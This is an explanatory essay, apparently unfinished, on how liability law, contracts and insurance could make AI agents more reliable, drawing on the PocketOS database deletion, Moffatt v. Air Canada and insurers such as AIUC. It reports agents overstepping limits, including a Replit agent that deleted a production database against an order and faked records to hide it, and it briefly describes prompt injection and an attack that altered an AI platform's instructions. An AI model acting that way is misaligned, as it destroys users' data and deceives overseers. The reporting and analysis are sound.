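# Insurance, contracts and liability as incentives to make AI agents reliable

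## How an agent's mistake becomes a company's cost

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal in plain language, plans the steps, and carries them out through other software with little human supervision. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, place orders and move money. When an agent gets one of these jobs wrong, the loss falls on the company using it, that company's customer, or a third party. Liability law, contracts and insurance together determine who bears the loss.

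Making a company pay for accidents compensates the people harmed and also gives the company a reason to prevent them. Some lawyers, economists and insurers hope that the same pressure will make AI agents more reliable. A reliable agent does its tasks correctly and consistently, copes with varied inputs, and fails in predictable and limited ways. For the pressure to work, the loss must fall on a company that can help prevent such mistakes, and there may be several such companies.

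### From the model to the customer

A developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, trains the underlying AI model. A vendor builds an agent on that model and sells it, as Cursor does with its coding agent and Harvey with its tools for lawyers. A deployer, perhaps a bank or a hospital, uses the agent. The other parties are the deployer's customers and bystanders who never dealt with any of these companies. One company can fill more than one role.

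In April 2026, a mistake by Cursor's AI agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, disrupted PocketOS, a small company that sells reservation software to car-rental firms. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, which wiped the live database and its backups in about nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described 30 hours of disruption and the loss of three months of reservations, until Railway restored the data from separate disaster backups.

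Several parties could have prevented the deletion. The model guessed that it would touch only test data, and Cursor's product let the command run without a human's approval. The agent held a digital key with full permissions, and Railway's interface carried out the deletion at once, although the same action on Railway's dashboard came with a 48-hour delay. Railway extended the delay to all deletions within days, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes, while Cursor and Anthropic had made no comparable statement. The disruption fell on PocketOS and the rental firms, and neither account records any payment to them by Railway, Cursor or Anthropic.

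A loss like this one can move along the chain through three channels.

Legal liability is a duty to pay for harm, and it can exist between parties who have no contract with each other. A rental firm might sue PocketOS, and PocketOS might sue Cursor.

A contract can change who bears the loss. With an indemnity, one party promises to cover specified losses of the other or legal claims against it. A liability cap limits how much one party must pay the other, and the party that suffered the loss bears the rest.

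Insurance moves the loss to an insurer outside the chain, in return for a premium paid in advance. Insurers distinguish a first-party loss, which is damage to the policyholder's own data, systems or business, from a third-party loss, which is what the policyholder owes to somebody else. PocketOS's missing reservations were a first-party loss, while a successful claim by a rental firm would have been a third-party loss. Companies usually buy cover in separate lines, and an agent's mistakes do not always fit into one of them. The actuary James Li gives hypothetical examples in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. An agent that leaks its login credentials causes a cyber loss. An agent that sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant causes a loss under errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Two agents that swap confidential client details while coordinating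 a task could trigger both lines.

### The Air Canada chatbot

The liability channel is easiest to follow in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small, much-cited dispute that the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for travel after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada ruled out claims after travel.

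Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, and there was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether a passenger could claim it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon, but Moffatt turned it down and brought a claim.

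Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada replied that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers did not have to check one page against another. The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff, but never produced them.

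On 14 February 2024, Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The ruling carries limited legal weight because the tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today points out, and hears only small claims, up to C$5,000, as the law firm Lerners LLP notes. It still shows how a customer's loss can become the deployer's cost, though in this case that took fifteen months and an unusually persistent customer.

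California has since barred Air Canada's argument. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to the fault of others. Foreseeability may matter a good deal. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), staff warned that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply the usual tests of blame to them.

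Li writes that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and that the law attributes their acts to their owners. That seems right, but it does not settle who pays. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China also held that an AI system is not a legal person, but it ruled against a user who had asked a chatbot about university admissions. The chatbot had given the user a false campus address and then promised ¥100,000 if the address proved wrong. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the court did not treat the promise as a statement of the provider's own intent, so the promise bound nobody. The court also classed generative AI as a service, not a product. This ruled out strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was, and left the user to prove fault. Air Canada's case was also decided under a fault standard, but the airline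 lost. Its chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to its own customer, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate.

Insurers have used the Air Canada case to promote their coverage. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market for companies that face claims over faulty AI products. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Begin Covering AI Mishap-Related Losses* (2025), Armilla said its policy would have covered the airline's loss if the chatbot had performed below expectations. That condition requires someone to establish beforehand how well the chatbot should perform.

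### Four kinds of failure

A wrong fare and a deleted database are different kinds of mistake with different remedies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) sorts agent failures into four types. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in insuring agents. His many co-authors include people from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic.

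Reliability failures are inconsistent results on similar tasks and a lack of protection against catastrophic error. They include hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Trout and colleagues use the Air Canada chatbot as their example, but the airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so outsiders can't be sure that a language model made up the policy the chatbot stated.

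In an alignment failure, the agent pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. This includes both misunderstanding and reward hacking, where a system scores well on a test or training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. In one alignment failure, a coding agent from the software company Replit was told to freeze all changes, but it deleted a production database and then faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion.

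An agent that reads outside text and operates tools creates new security vulnerabilities. For instance, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent may follow them. Trout and colleagues cite an attack on Lilli, the consultancy McKinsey's internal AI platform, which has more than 40,000 users. An autonomous agent found a flaw and within two hours could read and alter the platform's database, including the standing instructions that governed the AI.

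Multi-agent failures come from how the agents interact. In one study the report describes, two agents faced the same scam and each correctly judged it fake. They then agreed with each other instead of checking, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing.

These kinds of failure overlap. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the same Replit deletion as a failure of reliability. The label matters to whoever must prevent the next failure, though not to the customer who lost the database, because a confirmation prompt might stop the deletion but would not prevent the faked records.

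Rabanser and colleagues also show why an agent's average success rate is a poor guide to what it will cost. They break reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, by which they mean only that failures stay limited in severity. To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task several times, take its success rate *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half scores 1, while an agent that succeeds half of the time at every task scores 0. Both succeed 50% of the time, but only the first agent's deployer can learn which tasks not to give it. In early 2026, the researchers found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability across 15 models and two benchmarks.

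Safety is deliberately kept out of the overall score. The safety measure is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity, where the maximum severity is 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of its tasks, always with the worst severity, would score 0.99 but commit 2,000 severe violations over 200,000 tasks.

### The properties that safety researchers want

Customers complain about wrong refunds and lost data. Safety researchers also care about traits that a customer may never notice, and four of these make a fair yardstick for insurance, contracts and liability:

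- The agent reports its own errors honestly.
- It stays within the permissions it has.
- It behaves the same when nobody is watching.
- It commits no catastrophic act, even if the occasion for one is very rare.

Some developers have written down similar aims. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contains a few absolute limits for the company's Claude model, such as never helping with a bioweapons attack. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight. If Claude has doubts about a task, Anthropic wants it to raise concerns or decline, ideally before starting, and not to take drastic action on its own, partly because the same error can recur across many conversations. These aims don't guarantee how Claude will behave. The document dates from January 2026, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database three months later was running on a Claude model.

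### What a company gains by fixing its agent

Suppose a company's agent does 200,000 tasks a year, one task in 1,000 goes wrong, and each failure costs somebody $400. The 200 failures a year add up to a loss of $80,000. A fix that costs $30,000 a year would halve that loss.

If the company bears the whole loss, the $30,000 fix saves it $40,000, so it buys the fix and comes out $10,000 ahead. If it bears only a tenth of the loss, the fix saves it $4,000 and isn't worth buying, because the other $36,000 of benefit would go to other people. The company breaks even on the fix if it bears three quarters of the loss.

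A company can bear only a tenth of the loss without doing anything wrong, perhaps because only one wronged customer in ten brings a claim, as Moffatt did, or because a contract caps what the company owes. Splitting the loss has a similar effect. If the developer, vendor and deployer each bear a third, each would save about $13,300 from the $30,000 fix, so none of them will buy it alone. But a small share can be enough if it falls on a company whose repair helps every deployer. Suppose the developer can make the repair once, in the model, for the same $30,000, and 100 such deployers use the model. The repair now prevents $4 million of losses a year, so a developer that bears just 1% of them saves $40,000, which is more than the repair costs.

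Insurance can remove the deployer's incentive to buy the fix. Suppose the deployer bears the full $80,000 and buys a policy that covers all of it for a fixed premium. The fix now saves the deployer nothing, because the insurer would get the benefit. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Insurers try to reduce it with a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays first, and with premiums that fall when the risk falls. A premium discount of more than $30,000 would make the fix worth buying again.

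To offer that discount, an insurer has to know who has made the fix. Underwriting means judging a risk, deciding whether to cover it, and setting the price and conditions. Suppose one company has expected losses of $40,000, another has expected losses of $80,000, and an insurer cannot tell them apart. Ignoring its expenses, it charges both $60,000. The safer company may well decline while the riskier one accepts, leaving the insurer with $60,000 to cover expected claims of $80,000. Raising the price to $80,000 would give the safer company even less reason to buy. Economists call this problem adverse selection. An insurer can also protect itself with exclusions, which are clauses that remove a kind of loss from the policy. Some insurers now exclude AI losses from their ordinary policies.

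Finally, a company may be too poor to pay what it owes. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof." Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 million of harm to outsiders, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $30,000 would cost society far less than the harm it prevented. But a vendor with only $2 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $2,000. Liability insurance could give the vendor a financial reason to buy the safeguard, but only if the premium tracked the risk and the policy limit, the most the insurer will pay, were around $30 million. A company with $2 million to protect has little reason to buy so large a policy unless a customer or the law requires it.

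## The case that insurers will push agents towards reliability

An insurer that covers an agent's mistakes pays out less when the agent makes fewer of them. Some lawyers, insurers and start-up founders therefore think the right policy can more than offset the moral hazard that insurance creates, making a company more careful than it would be without insurance.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue set out the general argument in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) and condensed it in an article for the Cato Institute. They give two reasons why insurers want careful customers. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps more of it if the customer has fewer losses. An insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can also require it, charge less than its rivals and win business.

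The company whose agent causes $80,000 of losses a year could halve them with a $30,000 fix. Ignoring the insurers' expenses, one insurer offers full cover for $80,000. A second offers the same cover for $40,000, on condition that the company makes the fix. The company would pay $70,000 in all with the second insurer, so it chooses that offer, and its agent makes 100 fewer mistakes a year. But the second insurer has to know how much the fix reduces losses and be able to check that the company has made it.

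Ben-Shahar and Logue think insurers often know such things better than the government does. Courts hear only the disputes people bring to them, and agencies may inspect only a small sample of an industry. An insurer collects information from all its policyholders and loses money if it misreads that information. A discount also leaves the decision with the customer. If the same fix would cost another company $60,000, that company can turn down the $40,000 discount, whereas a regulation might force both companies to make the fix.

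Scholars have applied the argument to AI for several years. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, credit the legal scholar Anat Lior with the claim that insurance can encourage safer design and compensate victims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that Lior has also argued that insurance helps innovation and competition because small companies struggle to spread their risks alone.

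### AIUC's interest in the argument

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is the most active promoter of this view for AI agents, and it also sells the insurance. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee. AIUC publishes a certification standard for agents, AIUC-1, tests agents against it, and arranges insurance with established insurers. *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (TBPN Digest, 2026) reports that by February 2026 AIUC had issued a policy to the voice-AI company ElevenLabs covering data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations.

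Kvist told Goldman that top-down regulation is "hard to get right" and that AI companies were already retreating from their voluntary safety commitments. He presented insurance as a third option. Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, an interview with Kvist, notes that the institute's venture arm has invested in AIUC. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kvist and the co-founder Rajiv Dattani for The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, is also an investor in the company.

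The research has similar ties. Kvist and Dattani are among Trout's co-authors on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which discloses the conflict of interest. Trout finished the earlier academic paper before joining AIUC and without its funding. Nearly all the claims about what insurers will achieve for AI come from people who would profit if customers believed them, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

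### From application to claim

An insurer can refuse to cover a small vendor that sells a customer-service agent. The vendor could then lose sales, because large customers may want proof of insurance. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describe a chain in which a vendor needs safeguards to get insurance and needs insurance to win a contract. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz gave the example of Andrew Lee, who was launching an agent platform called Tasklet and wanted a policy partly to show to prospective business customers. The threat of refusal is weaker against a large developer that can back its promises with its own money.

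An insurer that accepts a vendor can charge it a lower premium for having safeguards. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that car insurers often take 20% off the premium for a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Kvist similarly expects agents that pass AIUC's audit to get better terms.

The insurer can also make some safeguards a condition of cover. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, which gives an engineer very little guidance. An insurer could set a specific rule, such as requiring a human to approve any refund above $500. It would then need someone to check that the vendor complies, because a vendor can easily claim to comply when it doesn't.

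Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that certain kinds of attack can succeed up to 25% of the time in AIUC's first round of tests. After the vendor adds safeguards, AIUC often sees such failure rates drop by 90%, which would reduce 25% to 2.5%. These are AIUC's own figures, and a vendor can block the attacks it has seen while remaining vulnerable to others. Labenz pointed to a study in which human attackers got past essentially every defence they faced. The improvement comes from testing and repair, before any insurer has paid a claim, so insurance contributes only if vendors take the tests to get cover or a lower price.

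A policy usually lasts a year, during which the vendor may change its agent many times, so AIUC requires new tests every quarter. Trout and colleagues also want premiums to rise with the amount of work an agent does, and payouts to depend on whether the policyholder has kept up good practice.

When something goes wrong, the insurer investigates. If it finds that the vendor lied about a safeguard in its application, it may be able to cancel the policy and refuse to pay. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this practice because checking the few customers who claim is much cheaper than checking everyone beforehand, and the prospect of losing cover still encourages honest answers. An insurer that covers hundreds of vendors may also notice that the same safeguard is missing in many claims, a pattern that a vendor couldn't see from its own failures alone. The insurer can then start asking for that safeguard.

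An insurer may pay for safety improvements that no single customer would buy. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurer, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged building in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. A brick house also protects the neighbours, which earns its owner nothing but benefits a company insuring the whole street. An insurer could likewise gain by funding the $30,000 repair that a developer could make once to save 100 deployers $4 million a year. If it covered just ten of those deployers, it would save $400,000 a year. It would still have to persuade the developer, with which it may have no contract.

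### Why the payer might judge better than the auditor

Many firms already offer to check AI systems, possibly more than 500 in the UK alone, though few if any are certified by the national accreditation body, according to Trout and colleagues. Their main objection is that these firms have too little to lose if they get it wrong. A firm that approves an agent that later deletes a customer's database may suffer damage to its reputation, but it doesn't have to pay for the customer's loss.

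Labenz put the best-known example of this problem to AIUC's founders. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies paid the credit rating agencies that rated their bonds. An agency that gave a poor rating could lose the client to a more generous rival, and many highly rated bonds went bad. Kvist answered that AIUC would have "skin in the game". Dattani said on The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while other insurers carry the risk. Those insurers would tie AIUC's pay to their profit on the policies. After large losses, Dattani said, "we don't get paid, or we get paid much less."

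That is a better incentive than a rating agency had, but a weaker one than an insurer has when it pays claims itself. AIUC can lose its share of the profit and perhaps its insurance partners. But it also collects a yearly certification fee from the vendors it judges, which gives it some of the rating agency's reason to keep its clients happy. Kvist broadly agreed with Labenz's guess that the fee runs from five to six figures.

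Insurers also want to keep clients. Trout notes that critics have found insurers setting prices too low to gain market share, and encouraging customers to comply superficially or hide information. Having to pay for losses makes an insurer careful only if it expects those losses to exceed what it earns from selling the policy.

### What insurers did for earlier technologies

Supporters rely heavily on history. In each of their main examples, insurers did something useful and harm fell, but other people were also working on the same problem.

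**Electrical equipment.** Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electricity was bringing new fire hazards into buildings. It wrote standards and tested products against them. No law required products to carry its mark, but insurers and shops came to expect it, and building codes later referred to its standards. Trout and colleagues give the modern example of a circuit breaker that detects dangerous electrical arcs. The laboratory investigated the technology in 1995 and issued a standard in 1996, and the US model electrical code required the device from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

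That is a fall of about 27%, but insurers probably don't deserve all the credit. The laboratory wrote the standard, the code required the device, and public authorities enforced the code. Insurers influenced the code, since they had also formed the association that drafts it, but they no longer fund the laboratory. Better wiring or appliances could account for some of the fall.

US car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. It crash-tests cars and publishes ratings, and it lobbied for compulsory airbags. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of this to design changes that the institute's ratings prompted. They also say the institute contributed to a 90% drop in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. It could have contributed only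 to the part of that drop that came after 1959, and federal regulators joined the effort less than a decade later.

The rollover figure is the better evidence because it concerns a specific danger that the institute rated. The institute's ratings are also the closest precedent for influencing AI developers. Insurers sold policies to drivers, not to carmakers, but the published ratings still gave carmakers a reason to change their designs. Published ratings of AI models might affect developers in the same way, if deployers took them into account.

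After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project. They pooled confidential records of past claims, studied what had gone wrong, and recommended practices to prevent it. Anaesthetists who adopted these practices had their premiums cut by 15% to 25%. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

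Trout and colleagues write that experts widely regard the project and other insurers' efforts as a major cause. But the anaesthetists' own society ran the project jointly with the insurers, and equipment improved in the same period, including the arrival of the pulse oximeter, which tracks the oxygen in a patient's blood. A 1991 Cato Institute article on malpractice found that a doctor's premium hardly reflected that doctor's own record, and that only about 10% of cases of negligence led to a claim. If insurers made anaesthesia safer, they probably did it mainly by pooling data and rewarding specific practices, rather than by charging careless doctors more. Insurers could take the same approach with agents before they can price each agent accurately, though it would depend on competitors sharing what they know.

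**Nuclear power.** The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed US operators how large their own uninsured losses could be. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which accredits training programmes, sends staff from other plants to inspect each plant, and pools incident reports. A mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, supports the institute by giving discounts to plants that do well. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that critical safety incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten while each plant produces more energy.

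Insurers had also made a good estimate of the danger beforehand. They expected about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the time estimated one per 20,000. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' rate would mean an incident about every four years, and the government's would mean one every 200 years. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

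Of the four examples, this one comes closest to real private regulation, with inspections backed by money. But the insurers' effect is also the hardest to isolate here, because federal regulators license and inspect the same plants, and every operator knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against the whole industry. Trout says the improvement came "in no small part thanks to insurers", which seems fair, but doesn't estimate how much they contributed.

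These are also examples that supporters chose. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without insurance, or with and without a particular insurer's requirements. The closest case that Ben-Shahar and Logue discuss is insurance for injured workers. They cite some direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers tied an employer's premium to its own claims, especially at larger firms.

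### Where the comparison with agents strains

Trout's theory is less favourable to agent insurance than the precedents are. Trout finds that insurance can make a company more careful only where something was already keeping it from taking enough care. The company might be too poor to pay for the harm it could do, or its founders might be overconfident. Trout therefore expects the largest gains in care for catastrophes that hit outsiders, and much smaller ones for minor accidents and for products that harm their own buyers, because those buyers can take their business elsewhere.

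Most of what AIUC offers to cover today, such as a wrong refund or a data leak, looks more like the second group. If a customer-service agent keeps inventing refunds, its vendor will lose customers whether or not anyone insures it. Supporters can reasonably reply that buyers can punish a bad agent only if they can recognise one, and Trout's list of distortions includes buyers who know less than the seller. An insurer's tests could help those buyers. But much of the benefit would then come from publishing reliable test results, which someone other than an insurer might also do.

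Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could improve AI agents much faster than they improved cars, because the cycle of developing a product, putting it to use and learning from the results is shorter. They estimate that this cycle takes about eight months for agents, compared with ten years for cars and fifty for nuclear plants. But they also report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. The arc-detecting circuit breaker took four years to go from investigation to code requirement. Over four years, twelve such doublings would make agents' tasks about 4,000 times as long.

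A standard written for the first of those agents would make little sense for the last, which is why AIUC revises its standard every quarter. Past claims also quickly become less useful, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely more on testing the current agent. A developer's update can also change thousands of companies' agents on the same day, whereas drivers replace their cars one at a time.

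### What has to go right

Supporters don't claim that this will happen by itself. Trout and colleagues say they are describing what is possible, not predicting it, and that good outcomes "are not the default". They blame competition, because every insurer would benefit from a shared record of agent failures, but an insurer that has collected its own data would rather use it to beat its rivals on price. US law lets insurers pool claims data, but they often choose not to. Cyber insurers had this problem for years before some large ones formed a data-sharing company in 2021.

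Competition can also weaken insurers' requirements. If one insurer asks for expensive safeguards and another doesn't, a vendor in a hurry may choose the second, particularly when premiums are low everywhere. Trout and colleagues would like reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to hold all insurers to minimum standards.

They argue that insurers have less reason to hoard data on agents than on cyberattacks. Figures on how often an agent hallucinates don't help attackers or expose anybody's personal details, and a private collection of data goes out of date within months. The first point is convincing, but the second could also deter insurers from building a shared collection, which would go out of date just as fast.

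Even if insurers cooperated perfectly, a liability insurer could sometimes reduce its payouts more cheaply with lawyers than with safer products. Trout accepts this criticism and thinks the only real remedy is for governments to assign liability more clearly and require companies to disclose more.

Trout gives the example of factories, where heavy machinery had sharply increased deaths and injuries. In the 1910s, American law made employers pay for workplace injuries, which gave insurers a reason to send in inspectors and safety engineers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though Trout says better technology also helped.

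## The case that the law must first make companies pay

Trout's factory example also supports the view that the law must come first. An employer's insurer gained little by preventing injuries until the law made employers pay for them. Before then, workers bore much of the cost. Some economists and lawyers expect the same order with AI agents. Insurance and contracts can move a loss from one company to another, but if an agent harms an outsider who has no right to compensation, the loss stays with the outsider.

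In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), the economist Steven Shavell compares lawsuits with accident insurance as ways of compensating victims. Lawsuits are far more expensive, costing a dollar or more in legal fees, time and other expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. Shavell concludes that if compensation were the only aim, society would do better to replace liability with insurance. The main justification for the cost of liability must therefore be that it gives people a reason to prevent harm.

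The argument is weaker for companies that suffer the loss themselves. Losing its reservations hurt PocketOS directly, without a court ruling. Shavell also accepts, much as Trout does for insurance, that liability adds little when the victims are a firm's own customers and understand the risk. Liability should therefore matter most for bystanders, and for customers who can't tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one.

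### What each standard rewards

In Shavell's basic model, a company spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident *p*(*x*) falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes harm *h*. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. For the company whose agent causes $80,000 of losses a year, this total is $80,000 without the $30,000 fix and $70,000 with it, because the fix halves the losses.

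Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. That means it faces exactly those two totals, so it buys the fix. A court needs to know only how large the harm was and who caused it.

Under negligence, the company pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. If the court expects the fix, the company can spend $30,000 on it and owe nothing more, or go without it and pay $80,000. It therefore buys the fix in this case too, but the victims bear the remaining $40,000 of harm.

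That $40,000 can determine whether the company runs the agent at all. Suppose the agent earns $50,000 a year and benefits nobody else. Under strict liability the company would lose $20,000 a year, so it would switch the agent off or wait for a better one. Under negligence it would make $20,000 a year and keep running the agent, although the agent does more harm than good. Shavell adds that negligence misses any conduct that courts find hard to judge, such as research and development.

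Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks this gap is especially serious for AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares it to how courts treat car crashes. They ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Suppose a developer does all the usual training and testing, and a criminal then gets round the model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

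Negligence therefore rewards care that a company can show to a court, such as the tests it ran and the industry standards it followed. A company gains nothing in court by doing better than the standard. Strict liability rewards a company for causing fewer harms by any means, including delaying a release. In the United States it applies mainly to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil wants courts to treat the training and release of the most advanced AI systems the same way.

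Product liability depends on the condition of the product. A maker can owe damages for a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or a missing warning, and one version of the test asks whether the product was as safe as consumers could legitimately expect. These rules reward designs without defects. But Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that no US state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Even if AI models are products, the rules would not cover many harms that involve no sale, such as those that occur when a developer uses a risky model internally or thieves steal one.

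In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues instead that a company should be liable for its agents as it is for its employees, since otherwise it could escape responsibility by replacing a human with software. An employer is usually liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it supervised them well. But the employee must have done something wrong, so a court would have to decide what counts as carelessness in software. Ramakrishnan regards that as a serious obstacle.

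### Failures that nobody foresaw

An agent chooses how to reach a goal, and it may choose a way that neither its user nor its developer thought of. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user didn't ask for this and the developer didn't plan it, so the agent's independence makes it hard for a court to find the intent and foresight it would normally look for.

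Negligence is the hardest claim to prove when an AI agent fails in a way nobody foresaw, because the victim must usually show that the harm was foreseeable. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes Anat Lior's proposal that courts ask whether the general type of failure was foreseeable, since everyone in the industry knows that agents sometimes pursue the wrong goal. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but not that it shows how to divide the blame between user, vendor and developer.

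Ramakrishnan would also let some victims reach a jury without proving what the developer did wrong. If a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people may expect, the jury could infer from the behaviour that the developer was careless. Product liability law already has a similar rule for malfunctions.

Strict liability covers more cases, since the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. But Weil describes it as covering only the foreseeable harms that come from whatever makes the activity dangerous. The owner of a pet tiger pays when it bites a neighbour, however strong the cage was, but probably not when the neighbour trips over the tiger's water bowl.

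So strict liability can cover a familiar kind of harm even when nobody foresaw how it would happen, as in most of the agent failures on record. Perhaps nobody foresaw that Cursor's agent would delete that particular storage volume, but an agent with permission to delete things could obviously delete the wrong one. All three standards could fail to cover a wholly new kind of harm, and no company could have taken a specific precaution against it. A company can still limit its agents' permissions, pay for research, or wait, and strict liability gives it more reason than negligence does to do the last two.

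### When the company cannot pay

These standards are all weaker incentives when a company is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If that person bought full liability insurance, 70% of the premium would cover losses they would otherwise never have to pay. In Shavell's model, buyers who care only about their average financial result never choose full insurance voluntarily.

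Shavell also finds that negligence can work better than strict liability for companies in this position. Take again the agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, but suppose that the $30,000 safeguard only halves that chance. The safeguard is still worth buying because it prevents $50,000 of expected harm. A vendor with $40 million in assets can lose at most that amount. Under strict liability, the safeguard cuts the vendor's expected loss from $40,000 to $20,000, and that $20,000 saving is too small to justify the price. Under negligence, a vendor with the safeguard owes nothing, so buying it removes the full $40,000 expected loss and is worthwhile. A vendor with less than $30 million wouldn't buy the safeguard under either rule. The advantage of negligence also depends on the court knowing which safeguard to expect.

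One remedy is to make insurance compulsory. Weil favours this, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a version in which the required cover grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that such requirements can keep out companies that have few assets but would do more good than harm. The requirements also tend to make companies more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers can't. Compulsory insurance therefore depends on insurers being able to judge agents, as voluntary insurance does.

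Insurers also have limited money. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil thought the largest policies a developer could buy cover around $10 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so Filan calculated that such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. Weil would start with a low limit and let developers prove that they could insure more.

A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make other AI firms pay any damages that the responsible firm couldn't afford. Each firm's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula could estimate from its computing power and its revenue from AI. The firms would have some reason to watch each other, as nuclear operators do. But computing power and revenue measure a firm's size better than how careful it is, so a formula based only on them wouldn't reduce a firm's share if it made its agents safer.

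### Charging for a near miss

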